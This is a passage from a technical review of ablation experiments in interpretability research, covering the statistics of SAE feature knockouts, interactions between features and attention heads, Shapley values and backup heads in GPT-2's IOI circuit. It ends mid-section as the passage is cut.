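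In one study, researchers removed each single-token feature wherever it was active in 4,096 short texts and measured the change in its token's logit. As controls, they removed random features from the same SAE whose average strength when active was within a factor of two of the tested feature's, and measured the effect at the same positions and on the same token. They compared the single-token features with their controls using a rank test for each layer, then applied a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all 208 layers at a 5% false discovery rate. The logit drop was significant in 178 layers, of which at most about nine should be false positives.

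| Model and SAE family | Significant layers | Median drop in logit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 0.0270 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 0.3744 | 97.7% |
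| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 0.0031 | 95.5% |

The result is solid for groups of features, but it doesn't identify which features in a layer have an effect, and in most of the models the typical effect is tiny. The metric is also unusual. A single-token feature is active when the model has just read its token, so the logit measures how likely the model is to repeat that token, which is rarely the behaviour anyone wants to explain.

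Cho and colleagues' controls may be weaker than they appear. They were matched to the tested features on strength when active, but a random feature is often inactive at the positions where another feature fires, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. The controls' median effect was zero to five decimal places in two of the seven configurations and at most 0.0012 in the others. If many controls were inactive, the comparison was little more than a test against zero.

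A further check used controls that were not single-token features but pointed as closely as possible towards the same token. The single-token features still had significantly larger effects in eight of nine tests. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, however, the average drop was 1.91 for the single-token features and 1.32 for the controls, about two thirds as large. The controls in this model were poorly matched in direction, and closer matches might have narrowed the gap further.

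Recovery, in the last column, is the share of features whose token keeps roughly its old rank after the ablation (no worse than twice its earlier rank, or fifth place). It is highest for the LlamaScope SAEs, and Cho and colleagues conclude that other features in the same layer make up for the missing one. But they read the rank directly from the ablated layer, before any later layer has run, so nothing can have reacted to the removal. High recovery must mean that the rest of the activation already favours the token. The difference in recovery could also come from the models rather than the SAEs, because the study used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other SAE families only on other models.

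### Decoy features

Knockoffs are decoys that a researcher adds to the data in order to see how often a method picks something worthless. (Despite the name, they have nothing to do with knockouts.) Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used them to look for features related to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, each with a positive or negative label. The procedure was:

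1. Record the strengths of the 512 most active features, out of 32,768, at layer 3 of Pythia-70M.
2. Generate a decoy for each feature from random numbers, with the same correlations to the other features as the original but without using the labels.
3. Train one classifier to predict the label from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero.
4. For each feature, calculate W = size of its weight − size of its decoy's weight.

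If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, its decoy is as likely as the feature itself to get the larger weight, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The method selects all features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest value for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

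With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. At most 11 features must have had a W of −0.158 or lower, since 12/129 is just under 0.1 and 13/129 is just over. The rule can never select fewer than ten features at this rate, because of the 1 in the numerator, so it is unsuitable for a behaviour that depends on two or three features.

The study tests features for association with the labels, not for causal effect, since Enkhbayar ablated none of them. The 129 features help predict whether a review is positive, but Pythia may not use them. The test may also have missed weak features, and when two features carry the same information, the classifier may give all the weight to one of them. The results therefore don't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations.

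The 10% rate is also approximate. It holds exactly if the decoys follow the same distribution as the real features, but Enkhbayar drew the decoys from a bell curve, and SAE features are often exactly zero. For example, the feature with the third-highest W was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. The results come from a single random draw of decoys, and another draw would probably give a somewhat different list of features.

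The counting rule can be adapted to causal effects. Burns and colleagues apply it to changes in a model's output after they replace parts of the input with plausible alternatives. For knockouts, W could be the effect of removing a single feature minus the effect of removing a matched random control. The rule would then select features with larger effects than comparable features, while limiting the share of mistaken selections. The guarantee requires independent values of W, so each feature should have its own control. Even then, correlated effects would make the error rate approximate.

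### How many prompts a test needs

Stricter thresholds produce fewer false positives but miss more real effects. The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If d is the average effect divided by its standard deviation across prompts, 80% power takes about

n = ((c + 0.84) / d)² prompts

where c is the threshold in standard errors and 0.84 is the extra distance needed for 80% power.

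| Features tested (Bonferroni) | c | Prompts for d = 0.5 | Prompts for d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 31 | 785 |
| 20 | 3.02 | 60 | 1,490 |
| 4,065 | 4.37 | 109 | 2,720 |

(These figures treat the standard deviation as known. Estimating it from the same prompts takes a few more.)

Testing 4,065 features instead of one requires only about 3.5 times as many prompts, but each feature must be ablated separately, so 109 prompts require up to 443,000 ablations. Using too few prompts wastes most of that effort, because real effects are likely to be missed. With 20 prompts and the Bonferroni threshold, the chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation is below 2%.

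A report of a negative result should therefore state the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits found on rare or common tokens work better on tokens of the same frequency, and found no reliable evidence that they do. They add that their test has 80% power only for advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model, so the study rules out large advantages but may have missed very small ones.

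### Why the largest effect shrinks

Features at the top of a ranking are usually there partly by luck. A feature with a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations may have a measured effect of 0.3 on one set of prompts and 0.7 on another, and it is more likely to reach the top in the second case. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse.

The overestimate is worst when power is low. With 20 prompts and the Bonferroni threshold for 4,065 features, a feature's measured effect must be at least 0.98 standard deviations to pass. A feature with a true effect of 0.5 that passes will therefore appear at least 1.96 times as strong as it is. With 109 prompts, the threshold falls to 0.42, and if a feature with the same true effect passes, its measured effect is on average only about 7% too high.

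Correcting for multiple testing does not remove this bias, because it changes which features pass but not their measured effects. Measuring the selected features again on new prompts, and reporting only the new figures, does remove it. For 20 selected features, 60 new prompts are enough for 80% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. The staged budget in the previous section already uses new prompts after the gradient estimates, but its top 20 features are selected by ranking exact effects, so they would need another new set.

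### One test for a whole set

A set ablation is a single test, no matter how many features the set contains. If the researcher chose the set in advance, the test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and 31 prompts are enough to detect a joint effect of half a standard deviation. Set ablation therefore has an advantage over single knockouts when each feature contributes a little. Suppose twenty features each have an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If 4,065 features are knocked out one at a time, detecting any one of the twenty at the corrected threshold takes about 2,700 prompts. If the twenty are ablated together, and their effects add up and vary independently across prompts, the joint effect is 0.45 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 40 prompts.

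The advantage disappears if the researcher chose the set using the same prompts. Suppose all 4,065 features have an average effect of zero, and a researcher removes the 20 with the largest measured effects together. Those 20 effects will average about 2.9 standard errors above zero by luck. If the effects add and are independent, the joint effect will be about 20 × 2.9 = 58 single-feature standard errors. The standard error of the sum is only √20 ≈ 4.5 times that of a single feature, so the joint effect lies about 13 of its own standard errors above zero. The set would pass any usual significance test even though its features have no average effect, and its joint effect would fall to around zero on new prompts.

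When a researcher selects features for their effects on certain prompts and then ablates them as a set on the same prompts, the measured effect tends to be too large. Comparing the set with random sets of the same size doesn't correct this, because the random sets weren't selected for their effects on those prompts. A milder form of the same bias arises when someone tries several sets and reports the best one. Each set tried counts as a test, even if the paper doesn't report it.

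### 1.4 million edges from 20 cells

For his exhaustive map of layer 5 in Geneformer, Kendiukhov ran the 4,065 knockouts on 20 cells and recorded how all 4,608 features changed at each of three later layers. He counted a pair of features as an edge if the effect size |d| was above 0.5 and the change had the same sign as the average change in more than 70% of the cells. This gave 1,393,850 edges, an average of 343 per removed feature. Kendiukhov reports no p-values for the edges and no correction for the number of pairs tested.

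The meaning of d depends on its divisor. The exhaustive study describes d only as a comparison of the intact and ablated activations. In the study that introduced the method, Kendiukhov defines d as the mean change divided by a "pooled standard deviation", but the procedure keeps a running record only of the changes, so the divisor is most likely the standard deviation of the changes across cells. If so, a large d means the change is consistent, but not necessarily large. For example, if a feature with a usual strength of 5 falls by 0.001 on average across cells, with a standard deviation of 0.001, its d is −1.

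Neither study estimates how many edges chance alone would produce, but the settings allow a rough estimate. There are 4,065 × 3 × 4,608 ≈ 56.2 million pairs, of which 2.5% became edges. With 20 cells, a d of 0.5 is 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.2 standard errors from zero. If the changes followed a bell curve around zero, about 3.8% of pairs would exceed that in either direction, or 2.1 million edges.

The consistency filter requires the same sign in at least 15 of the 20 cells. Slightly more than half of the chance edges would pass it, because a d above 0.5 already implies that most of the changes have the same sign. About 1.1 million chance edges would remain, or 275 per removed feature, compared with a median of 284 in Kendiukhov's map.

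Silent features make this estimate too high. The SAEs allow only 32 active features per token, so many of the 4,608 features at a later layer may be silent in a given cell both before and after the ablation. Their change is zero and has no sign. A pair can become an edge only if the later feature changes in at least 15 cells. If half of the pairs met this condition, about 550,000 edges would arise by chance, but the true share is unknown. Silence among the removed features matters less. A removed feature that was silent in more than five cells could not have any edges, and only eight of the 4,065 had none.

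Kendiukhov's earlier study suggests that many of the edges are real. It used the same thresholds on 200 cells, where a d of 0.5 is about seven standard errors from zero, so chance should produce almost no edges. The 30 features it removed at layer 5 still had an average of 191 edges to layer 6 and 62 to layer 17, compared with 171 and 63 in the exhaustive map. If all 4,065 features had as many real edges as those 30, almost none of the edges in the exhaustive map would be due to chance. But Kendiukhov chose the 30 for their rich biological annotations, and they may have stronger effects than most.

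The most connected features are harder to explain by chance. Seventy-two features had more than 1,000 edges, and the top one had 2,138. But all the edges of one feature come from the same 20 cells, and the later features are correlated with one another, so chance edges would tend to cluster. Kendiukhov emphasises that eight of the top 20 features (40%) have no annotation. The share among all features is similar, at 46%, so annotation seems to be a poor guide to which features have many edges.

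Removing 30 randomly chosen features on 200 new cells would show what share of their edges persists. This would take about 80 minutes at the speed of the original run.

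## How the effects of several features combine

Removing several features together can have a much larger or smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects, even when those are known exactly. Interactions between the features account for the difference, and the signs of these interactions are clues to how the features depend on one another.

### Expanding a joint effect

For three features, the interaction is the joint effect minus the three single effects and the interactions of the three pairs. With J for the effect of removing a set and I for an interaction:

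I(ABC) = J(ABC) − J(A) − J(B) − J(C) − I(AB) − I(AC) − I(BC)

Here are the invented features A and B from the first section again, together with a new feature, C.

| Removed | Effect J | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | – |
| B | 0.2 | – |
| C | 0.5 | – |
| A and B | 3.0 | 3.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| A, B and C | 3.2 | 3.2 − 1.0 − 2.3 = −0.1 |

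Moving the terms to the other side gives the joint effect again: 3.2 = (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5) + (2.5 + 0 − 0.2) − 0.1. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general rule for components such as attention heads, and the algebra is the same for features:

J(S) = the single effects of all members of S + I(T) for every subset T of S with two or more members

The rule holds in any network, because each interaction is whatever the smaller subsets leave unexplained. But the expansion has many terms. Sixteen features have 120 pairs and 65,399 larger subsets, so the expansion is useful only if most of the interactions among three or more features are small enough to ignore.

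The effects of removing several SAE features often seem to be roughly additive. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 strongest features at one layer and token of each prompt and removed random subsets of them. They tested three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on six behaviours, including IOI and subject–verb agreement. Using 256 subsets per prompt, they fitted one formula with a term for each feature and another that also had a term for each pair. They then used each formula to rank 128 other subsets by the model's response. The correlation between predicted and actual ranks averaged 0.978 without the pair terms and 0.996 with them, and the pair terms helped in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

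This additivity depends partly on using SAE features. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 directions with random rotations of them, which span the same space, adding up single terms worked less well in every combination. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the share of the variation left unexplained rose from 2.2% to 12.0%. (For comparison, a pair like A and B would leave 26% unexplained.)

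Single knockouts may predict joint effects less well than the fitted formula does, because each term in the formula is a feature's average effect when about half of the other 15 features are missing. For A and B, the fitted terms would be 1.55 and 1.45, far above the single effects. The experiment also left every feature outside the 16 in place, so it could not detect interactions with them. Additivity was much weaker when Ma and colleagues combined features to steer a model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The rank correlation there was 0.587 without pair terms and 0.779 with them.

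### What the sign of an interaction means

Suppose a network's output depends on two inputs, a and b, which are both 1, and removing an input sets it to 0.

| Output | Effect of removing a | Effect of removing b | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger of a and b | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The smaller of a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the output is the maximum of two equal inputs, removing one changes nothing, but removing both reduces the output to zero, so the interaction is positive. If the output is the minimum, removing either input reduces it to zero and removing the other has no further effect, so the interaction is negative. When the inputs are unequal, the size of the interaction equals the smaller input. For inputs of 3 and 2, the interaction is +2 for the maximum and −2 for the minimum.

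Testing features in pairs can miss this structure. If the output is the largest of three equal inputs, removing any one or two has no effect, so all the single effects and pair interactions are zero, and only the interaction of all three is positive.

A real component can have a positive interaction with one component and a negative interaction with another. Vaidvanathan and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should prefer endings above 32. Removing MLP layer 1 lowered the metric by 0.374, removing layer 2 by 0.517, and removing both by 1.107. The interaction is +0.216, which suggests that the two layers partly do the same job. Layer 2's interaction with layer 0 is −0.391, probably because layer 2 uses what layer 0 computes.

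A chain, in which one part works through another, also gives a negative interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit and each earlier head that feeds it information, 36 pairs in all. Every interaction was negative, from −0.004 to −0.503. The largest was between head 5 of layer 5, an induction head with a single effect of 1.08, and head 6 of layer 8, an S-inhibition head with a single effect of 1.21. If the induction head acted only through this S-inhibition head, the interaction would be −1.08. The measured interaction is about half that, so roughly half of the induction head's effect must take other routes, presumably through the other three S-inhibition heads.

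These sign rules assume that both parts help with the task. The negative name movers harm it, and they too depend on the S-inhibition heads, but all eight of their interactions with those heads are positive. Removing head 6 of layer 8 changes the single effect of one negative name mover from −1.25 to −0.62. The name mover then does half as much harm, and the interaction is +0.63 because −0.62 is higher than −1.25. A positive interaction is therefore evidence of overlap only if the single effects are not negative.

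### The interaction inside a single knockout

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that interactions matter even when a researcher ablates only one head, because the measured effect depends on what the rest of the model does.

Their argument uses a clean prompt, on which the model does the task, and an altered prompt, which supplies the replacement values. There are two ways to measure the effect of one head:

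- Clean-input effect = Y(clean prompt) − Y(clean prompt, with the head's output from the altered prompt)
- Altered-input effect = Y(altered prompt, with the head's output from the clean prompt) − Y(altered prompt)

The clean-input effect is the ordinary single knockout. The altered-input effect starts from a run in which everything has its altered value and restores only the head. It therefore gives the head's effect when the rest of the model no longer carries the clean information. The difference between the two is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model:

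interaction with the rest = altered-input effect − clean-input effect

(Vaidvanathan and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their values have the opposite sign.)

In the toy model whose output is the larger input, input *a* has a clean-input effect of 0 and an altered-input effect of 1. If the output is the smaller input, these effects are 1 and 0, respectively. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these cases OR and AND gates and proves a matching result for whole circuits. Altering parts of a clean run fully recovers AND gates but not OR gates, while restoring parts of an altered run does the reverse. Both methods recover gates that add their inputs.

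The IOI circuit contains large interactions of both signs.

| Head | Role | Clean-input effect | Altered-input effect | Interaction with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) | Name mover | +0.294 | +2.575 | +2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −0.473 | +1.085 | +1.558 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | +1.214 | −0.021 | −1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +1.082 | +0.020 | −1.062 |

L9H9 can raise the correct name's lead by 2.575 almost on its own, but removing it from the intact model lowers the lead by only 0.294. Of the 144 heads, it ranks first by effect on the altered input but twelfth by effect on the clean input. A single knockout even makes L9H6 seem harmful, although restoring it alone helps.

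The S-inhibition head L8H6 shows the opposite pattern, ranking first by the clean-input effect and 133rd by the altered-input effect. This is probably because the altered prompts use different names. L8H6 only steers the name movers away from "John", and when neither "John" nor "Mary" is in the prompt, the name movers cannot copy either name. Using the altered-input effect alone would therefore miss nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name.

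How much the two measures disagree depends on the altered prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in each model by each effect and calculated the rank correlation.

| Model and task | Altered prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | One word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | New names, none repeated | 0.509 |
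| GPT-2 medium, IOI | New names, none repeated | 0.15 |

High agreement does not make the altered prompt a better choice. When the names are swapped, one name still occurs twice, so replacing an induction head's output changes little. Ranking heads by the clean-input effect would then leave all four induction heads out of the top 26.

### Distance and curvature

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the size of the interaction:

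size of the interaction ≤ change in the head's output × change in everything that bypasses the head × greatest curvature of the later layers

The changes are the distances between the clean and altered values. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the metric changes as the activation moves, and it is zero if the later layers respond linearly.

Suppose the later layers compute Y = 4z − z², the curve from the discussion of gradients, where z is the head's output plus everything else. Both parts are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one. In the clean run, z is 2 and Y is 4. Removing the head lowers z to 1 and Y to 3, so the clean-input effect is 1. In the altered run, z and Y are 0, and restoring the head raises Y to 3, so the altered-input effect is 3. The interaction is 2, which equals the limit, 1 × 1 × 2, because this curve has a curvature of 2 everywhere. If the head's output changed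 by half as much, the interaction would be half as large.

Real heads behave roughly this way. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved the outputs of six IOI heads step by step from clean to altered values, the interactions grew almost in proportion to how far the outputs had moved.

The same reasoning applies to two SAE features in one layer. Setting a feature to zero moves the activation by the feature's strength, so the interaction of the two is at most f₁ × f₂ × the greatest curvature. Strong features can therefore interact more than weak ones. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, removing only half of each feature's strength made the effects closer to additive in eight of nine settings, which is consistent with this bound.

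Low curvature also limits what researchers can learn from artificial test cases. The program Tracr converts hand-written algorithms into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 Tracr models and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. A method for finding circuits may pass tests on such models and still fail on a trained language model, where interactions are common.

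### French features that do more together

SAE features can also do more damage together than the sum of their single effects. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that are much more active in one language than in nine others. In Gemma 2 2B, they removed the two most French features of each layer, separately and together, and measured how much the model's loss rose on French, Spanish and Japanese text. (They removed everything in the activation that pointed along a feature's direction, which can include parts of other features.)

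In some layers, removing both features raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the rises from removing each one alone. On Spanish and Japanese, the joint rise was about equal to the sum. Deng and colleagues conclude that the features of a language work in synergy.

The features may be backups for each other, but the metric alone can produce the same result. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the correct one leads by 4 logits, and each of two features contributes 3 logits to that lead.

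| Removed | Lead of the correct token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.02 |
| One feature | 1 | 0.31 |
| Both features | −2 | 2.13 |

The two features' effects on the lead add exactly, so they don't interact when the metric is the logit difference. But the loss rises by 0.30 when one feature is missing and by 2.11 when both are, about 3.6 times the sum of the two single effects. This is because losing some of the lead barely raises the loss while the correct token is far ahead, but once it has fallen behind, each further logit it loses adds nearly 1 to the loss.

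The comparison with other languages does not rule out that the synergy comes from the metric. Removing the French features hardly changed the loss on Japanese, and small changes tend to be additive however the features interact, as the limit from distance and curvature implies. Repeating the experiment with logit differences would show whether the synergy comes from the features or the metric.

### Less than the sum in Geneformer

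In Geneformer, the model of gene activity, joint effects were nearly always smaller than the sum. Kendiukhov removed SAE features with related biological annotations and measured the changes in features at layer 17, the last layer. For three features he calculated:

R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

Here d is the standardised change in a later feature, the same measure Kendiukhov used for his map of edges. The median ratio was 0.74 for 20 pairs, and the average was 0.59 for seven triples from the same biological pathway. In 5,000 comparisons with triples, the joint effect exceeded the sum only seven times. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy and concludes that the model has no logical gates that need several features of a pathway at once.

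The toy models suggest nearly the opposite. If the features were redundant, so that any one of them was enough, removing one would do little, and removing them all would have a larger effect than the sum of the single removals. With a gate that needs all its inputs, the joint effect is smaller than that sum. The results therefore count against backups among the tested features but do not rule out AND gates.

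A chain is another plausible explanation, because each triple took one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. In an earlier study with different SAEs, Kendiukhov found chains of related features across layers. Removing a DNA-damage feature at layer 0 weakened a DNA-damage feature at layer 5 (d = −3.84), and removing the layer 5 feature weakened a cell-division feature at layer 17 (d = −2.66). Once the layer 0 feature has been removed, removing the layer 5 feature as well should change less. In the same study, 80.1% of the edges were negative, meaning that removing the earlier feature weakened the later one. Kendiukhov took this as a sign that the features hold necessary rather than redundant information.

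Saturation would also reduce the ratio. The strength of an SAE feature cannot fall below zero, so if removing A already reduces a later feature to zero, removing B as well cannot weaken it further.

The features may not interact at all. The effect size d is most likely the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across cells. Suppose two features cause changes that have the same mean and standard deviation, add together, and vary independently from cell to cell. Removing both features doubles the average change but multiplies the standard deviation by √2, so d grows only by a factor of √2.

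| Assumption about the features | Ratio for two | Ratio for three |
|---|---|---|
| Changes add, and R uses average changes | 1 | 1 |
| Changes add, and R uses d | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| The later feature needs every input | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Measured in Geneformer | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The measured ratios almost exactly match those expected if the effects add and only dividing by the standard deviation makes them look smaller. The match could be a coincidence, because real features have unequal effects that are often correlated. The absolute values in R introduce another bias. If one removal gives d = −1, another gives d = +0.5, and the effects add, R is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 rather than 1. Recalculating the ratios from signed average changes, without dividing by the standard deviation, would avoid both problems.

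Kendiukhov also describes the fall from 0.74 to 0.59 as redundancy that deepens when more features are involved. Some fall is inevitable, because three features have three pair interactions. If each feature alone has an effect of 1, a ratio of 0.74 means that each pair has a joint effect of 1.48 and an interaction of −0.52. With only these pair interactions, the joint effect of three features would be 3 − 3 × 0.52 = 1.44, a ratio of 0.48. The measured ratio of 0.59 corresponds to a joint effect of 1.77, so the three-way interaction would be about +0.33, which increases the joint effect.

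### Scoring pairs while pruning

Researchers who want a small set of features can take interactions into account when choosing them. To decide whether to keep a borderline transcoder feature b, Chen and colleagues test it with an already selected feature c and calculate:

synergy(b, c) = M(b, c) − M(b) − M(c)

M is how much of the metric the features recover, so the signs are the reverse of those for ablation. Two features that can replace each other have negative synergy, and two that are useful only together have positive synergy. The method takes a feature's median synergy with eight partners, rescales it, and adds three times the result to the feature's gradient score. It ignores negative values, so a feature is not penalized for overlapping with others.

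In Llama-3.2-1B, this saved a layer 0 feature that responds to words starting with "J". The feature had positive synergy (+0.156) with a layer 5 feature for given names, which may detect names partly from their initial letter. Its synergy with another layer 0 feature, specific to "Jacob", was −0.375, as expected for two features that carry some of the same information.

The gain was largest for small sets. On IOI, Chen and colleagues kept the top 50 features and measured how far the output moved from the original model's output (lower is better).

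| Ranking | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | 0.91 | 1.33 |
| Gradient estimate and pair scores | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Exact single effect | 0.81 | 1.26 |

Fifty features chosen using pair scores did about as well as 75 chosen by gradients alone. With 200 features, the pair scores made no difference. On Gemma, ranking features by their exact individual effects did as well as using pair scores at 50 features. Some of the improvement may therefore come from measuring effects exactly instead of estimating them with gradients, since calculating a pair's synergy also requires the exact individual effect of each feature.

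### Sharing a joint effect with Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each feature one number that takes interactions into account. It averages the feature's effect over every order in which the features in the set could be removed. Features A and B, for example, can be removed in two orders.

| Order of removal | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.3 | 2.7 |
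| B, then A | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.55 | 1.45 |

The two values add up to the joint effect of 3.0. In terms of the expansion, each feature keeps its single effect and gets an equal share of every interaction it takes part in:

Shapley value of i = J(i) + ½ × its pair interactions + ⅓ × its three-way interactions + …

For A this is 0.3 + ½ × 2.5 = 1.55. Adding C to the set gives 1.52 for A, 1.32 for B and 0.37 for C, which add up to 3.2 apart from rounding.

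*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies Shapley values to the units of neural networks by removing many different groups of units. The paper emphasises that this is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies four conditions, one of which is that a unit that never contributes anything gets zero. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide a single attention head's importance among the queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and the values, which determine what it copies. The calculation can be exact because there are only three parts.

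For larger sets, researchers have to sample orders or leave out terms. With 80 features, 100 random orders take about 8,000 runs per prompt. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) leaves out interactions among three or more attention heads when choosing which heads to prune. It calculates the pair interactions from the entropy (unpredictability) of the heads' attention patterns, not from ablations.

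The average conceals how the features are related. In the following toy models, each input has the same Shapley value.

| Output, with a = b = 1 | Effect of a if removed first | Effect of a if removed last | Shapley value of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger of a and b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ½a + ½b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The smaller of a and b | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A Shapley value of 0.5 could therefore belong to a backup, an independent contributor or an input the output requires. Opposite effects can also cancel. As a group, the heads outside the IOI circuit have an effect of 1.44 while the circuit is in place and −1.08 once it is removed. Their Shapley value is the average of the two, only 0.18, even though removing them matters in both cases.

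Most ablation orders also involve heavily damaged models. In a random order of 80 features, each feature is ablated after about 40 others on average, and its effect at that point may have little to do with its role in the intact model.

Reporting each feature's effect when it is removed first and when it is removed last avoids much of this loss of information. For a set like Hoang and colleagues' nine in-context features, this takes 19 ablated runs per prompt, compared with 511 for exact Shapley values. Nine of the 19 runs remove one feature each, nine remove all but one, and one removes all nine.

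## Why removing an important feature may change nothing

A single knockout can have no effect even when the model uses the feature for the behaviour, because the model may have another way to produce the same output once the feature is gone. Testing more prompts can't distinguish this case from one where the model doesn't use the feature, because it only measures the same effect more precisely.

### Four causes of a missing effect

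Removing a feature may change nothing because a backup takes over, meaning a part that contributes little in the intact model and more once another part is gone, like the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. Only parts later in the network can respond this way, since an ablation can't change anything the model computes before it or beside it. Other features in the ablated layer keep their old strengths, but they can still make the knockout look harmless if one of them is enough for the later layers.

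The SAE may also have divided one concept among several features. If these are active on the same input, removing one leaves the others in place. If they are active on different inputs, removing one has its full effect on some prompts and none on the rest, so the average across prompts understates that effect, much as it did for Munigety's fifteen name features. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a language model represents the characters it speaks as, assumed about 2.5 features per concept, in line with published estimates of 1.5 to 3 for other SAEs. Each feature would then be active on about 40% of the relevant prompts, and an effect of 1.0 on those prompts would average 0.4 across all the relevant prompts.

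Splitting has a variant called absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for capital cities and another for Paris. Training penalises the SAE for activating two features where one would do, so the Paris feature may include the capital-city direction while the general feature doesn't activate on "Paris". Removing the general feature then has no effect on prompts about Paris, even if the model relies on Paris being a capital.

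Removing a feature at one token may change nothing because the model can read the same information at another. Attention can copy the information to several tokens before the ablated layer, and a later attention layer can read it from any of them. The choice of tokens to ablate therefore matters, as two related features from Danilov and colleagues show. One, linked to speaking as a character, is active on only 1 to 3% of tokens, mainly at the line break just before the reply. The other is active on 21 to 43%, in long stretches of the character's speech. A knockout at only the last token of the prompt would remove most of the first feature's activity but little of the second's.

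Finally, later layers can restore the output without any backup. Before each attention and MLP layer, and again before the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose the size is 10 and the part that favours the right answer is 4, so the next layer receives 4/10 = 0.40. If an ablation reduces that part to 3 and the size to 9, the next layer receives 3/9 ≈ 0.33. It would have received 0.30 if the size had stayed at 10, so the smaller size undoes a third of the loss.

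Components that normally oppose the answer can also stop doing so. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the three name movers changed the single effect of the negative name mover L10H7 from −1.25 to +0.27. The head went from opposing the answer to slightly supporting it, which offsets some of the damage. It isn't a backup in the usual sense, because it was already quite active before the removal.

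### Eleven heads that looked unimportant

The best measurements of backup behavior come from attention heads. Gong and colleagues set heads of GPT-2 small to zero on IOI prompts. The intact model had a logit difference of 2.57 on these prompts.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

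The three name movers write the answer to the output, yet their single effects average only 0.1, so someone ranking heads by single knockouts could easily discard them. Ablating all three together wouldn't reveal their importance either, since it lowers performance by only 0.28. The drop becomes large only when the eight backups are removed too. Removing the backups lowers performance by 0.30 while the name movers are present, and by a further 1.02 once they are gone.

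Even the larger set doesn't account for the whole behaviour. With all eleven heads removed, the logit difference is still 1.27, about half its original value, and accuracy is 71%.

Gong and colleagues also calculated how much each group adds directly to the logit difference, excluding its effects through later parts of the model.

| Group | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
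| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.1 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.2 |

Gong and colleagues credit the backups with keeping the loss small, but by this calculation the backups supplied slightly less than half of the compensation. The rest came from heads outside both groups, which went from lowering the right name's score, on balance, to raising it. The change in L10H7 probably accounts for much of that shift. Some of the increase in the backups and in these other heads may also come from the final normalisation, because the calculation uses the values from each run.

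### Conditional co-ablation

To find backups systematically, Gong and colleagues measure every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set. They call the method conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. For the IOI test, the primary set S was the three name movers and the candidates were the other 141 heads:

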